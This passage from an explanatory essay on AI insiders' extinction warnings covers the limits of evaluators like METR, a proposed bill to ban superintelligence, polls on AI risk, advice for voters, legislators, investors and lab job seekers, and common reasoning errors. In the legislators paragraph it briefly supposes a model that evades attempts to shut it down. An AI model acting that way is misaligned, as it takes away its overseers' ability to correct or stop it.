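A good evaluator's report could change a reader's estimate much more than a resignation could. If METR would raise the alarm in 80% of cases where the danger is real and in 5% of cases where it isn't, an alarm would have a likelihood ratio of 16 and would raise the reader's estimate from 4.8% to about 45%. A clean report would have a ratio of about 0.2 and would bring the estimate from 4.8% back to 1%. These assumptions are generous, because an evaluator can examine only models that already exist. But they show why a company's power over publication matters so much. If it could suppress bad reports, outsiders would see only clean ones and could learn little from them.

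Other limits are harder to fix. The companies invited these evaluators and could stop inviting them. Six people can follow only a small part of what a large company does. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, used to work at OpenAI, so METR's judgement isn't fully independent of the people who produced the warnings. Holding a laboratory's secrets also makes evaluators targets for attackers. METR disclosed two security incidents this year, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got nothing sensitive. METR has at least raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but an evaluator that finds something terrible can only report it, not make the company stop.

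### How politicians and the public responded

The most drastic proposal in Congress came two weeks after Coxon's post. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes a bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems, and some violations could be punished by up to 20 years in prison.

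Several current employees of AI labs endorsed it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and said people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, said that on the present path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". People who say they build AI only because rivals do should support limits on their own employer, as these two have.

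The bill defines superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. The first part is vague, since AI already exceeds people at many mental tasks, and the second, though closer to the real worry, is very hard to test safely. An American law also wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight. Some Democrats want less sweeping measures. Senator Chris Van Hollen asked for "mandatory safeguards and a comprehensive testing regime", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026).

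In a *Politico* poll of 2,064 American adults, taken from 13 to 15 September, about half thought that AI leaders who give these warnings believe them, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) also reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity.

People could believe the leaders without trusting them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published two weeks later, found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies, and 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development.

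Support for a pause depends on the other options a poll offers. In the *Politico* poll, 48% preferred to pause AI development and 31% to continue. Quinnipiac gave people four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI rather than stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) put the share who held that view at 64%.

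Democrats and Republicans differ on AI's risks, though less than on many subjects. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. In the *Politico* poll, 60% of Trump's voters saw at least a moderate risk of extinction.

These percentages are not further evidence of danger. Most respondents know about the risk from the same few insiders, so the worry of millions of people may add no evidence beyond the warnings of the three researchers they heard it from.

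### What follows for different people

In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) reports that a friend asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". Private precautions are little use against extinction, since a bunker is unlikely to stop a superintelligence. They can help with smaller disasters, such as a cyberattack that cuts off power for a week, so keeping a few days of food and water makes sense at any p(doom).

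A citizen's main influence is political, and few people use it on AI risk. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll from about three months before Coxon's post in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A worried voter can tell a representative, and will probably get further by asking for a specific law than by describing the fear. Forlini criticized Coxon for giving regulators no documents or examples to act on.

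Legislators can start with measures that are worthwhile whether the risk is 0.1% or 10%. Whistleblower protection, mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and outside evaluators whom companies can't fire would help with ordinary accidents as well as extreme ones. Stricter measures are easier to defend if the law states in advance what would trigger them, such as a model that evades attempts to shut it down. Legislators could then respond to something that had happened without first having to agree on a forecast.

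Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) offered investors a set of spoof risk factors. Investors can hardly price extinction, because if everyone dies, Anthropic's shares will be worthless, but so will government bonds and gold. The risk therefore gives them no reason to prefer one asset to another, and a high share price is no evidence that they think the warnings are false. They have more reason to consider disasters that Anthropic's customers would survive, and the lawsuits and bans that might follow.

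Like Maya and Tom, someone with a job offer from a frontier laboratory has to ask how that particular job would affect the risk. Before they start, they should write down their own estimate and what would make them leave, because after a year of owning shares and working with frightened or reassuring colleagues, they will find it harder to tell which of their opinions are their own. They should also ask what the exit agreement forbids and whether they may speak to outside evaluators, given what happened to Korbak at OpenAI. Coxon asked researchers already in the job, "Should you put your head down because 'it's happening anyway'?"

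### Common errors

Some mistakes come up again and again in arguments about the warnings:

- People treat sincerity as proof, when a researcher who gives up a fortune has shown only that he believes the warning.
- People treat hypocrisy as refutation. A doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes, and a company that races to build AI can be right that the race is dangerous.
- People count headlines instead of witnesses. Coxon's post was the testimony of one man, however many people read it.
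- People average figures for different outcomes, such as Hubinger's 10% and Amodei's 25%.
- People jump from the danger to their favourite remedy, but a 10% risk can't show that a ban, a treaty or a faster American laboratory would work.
- People hear "nobody knows" as "it won't happen". If nobody knows how likely extinction is, then nobody knows that it is unlikely enough to ignore.
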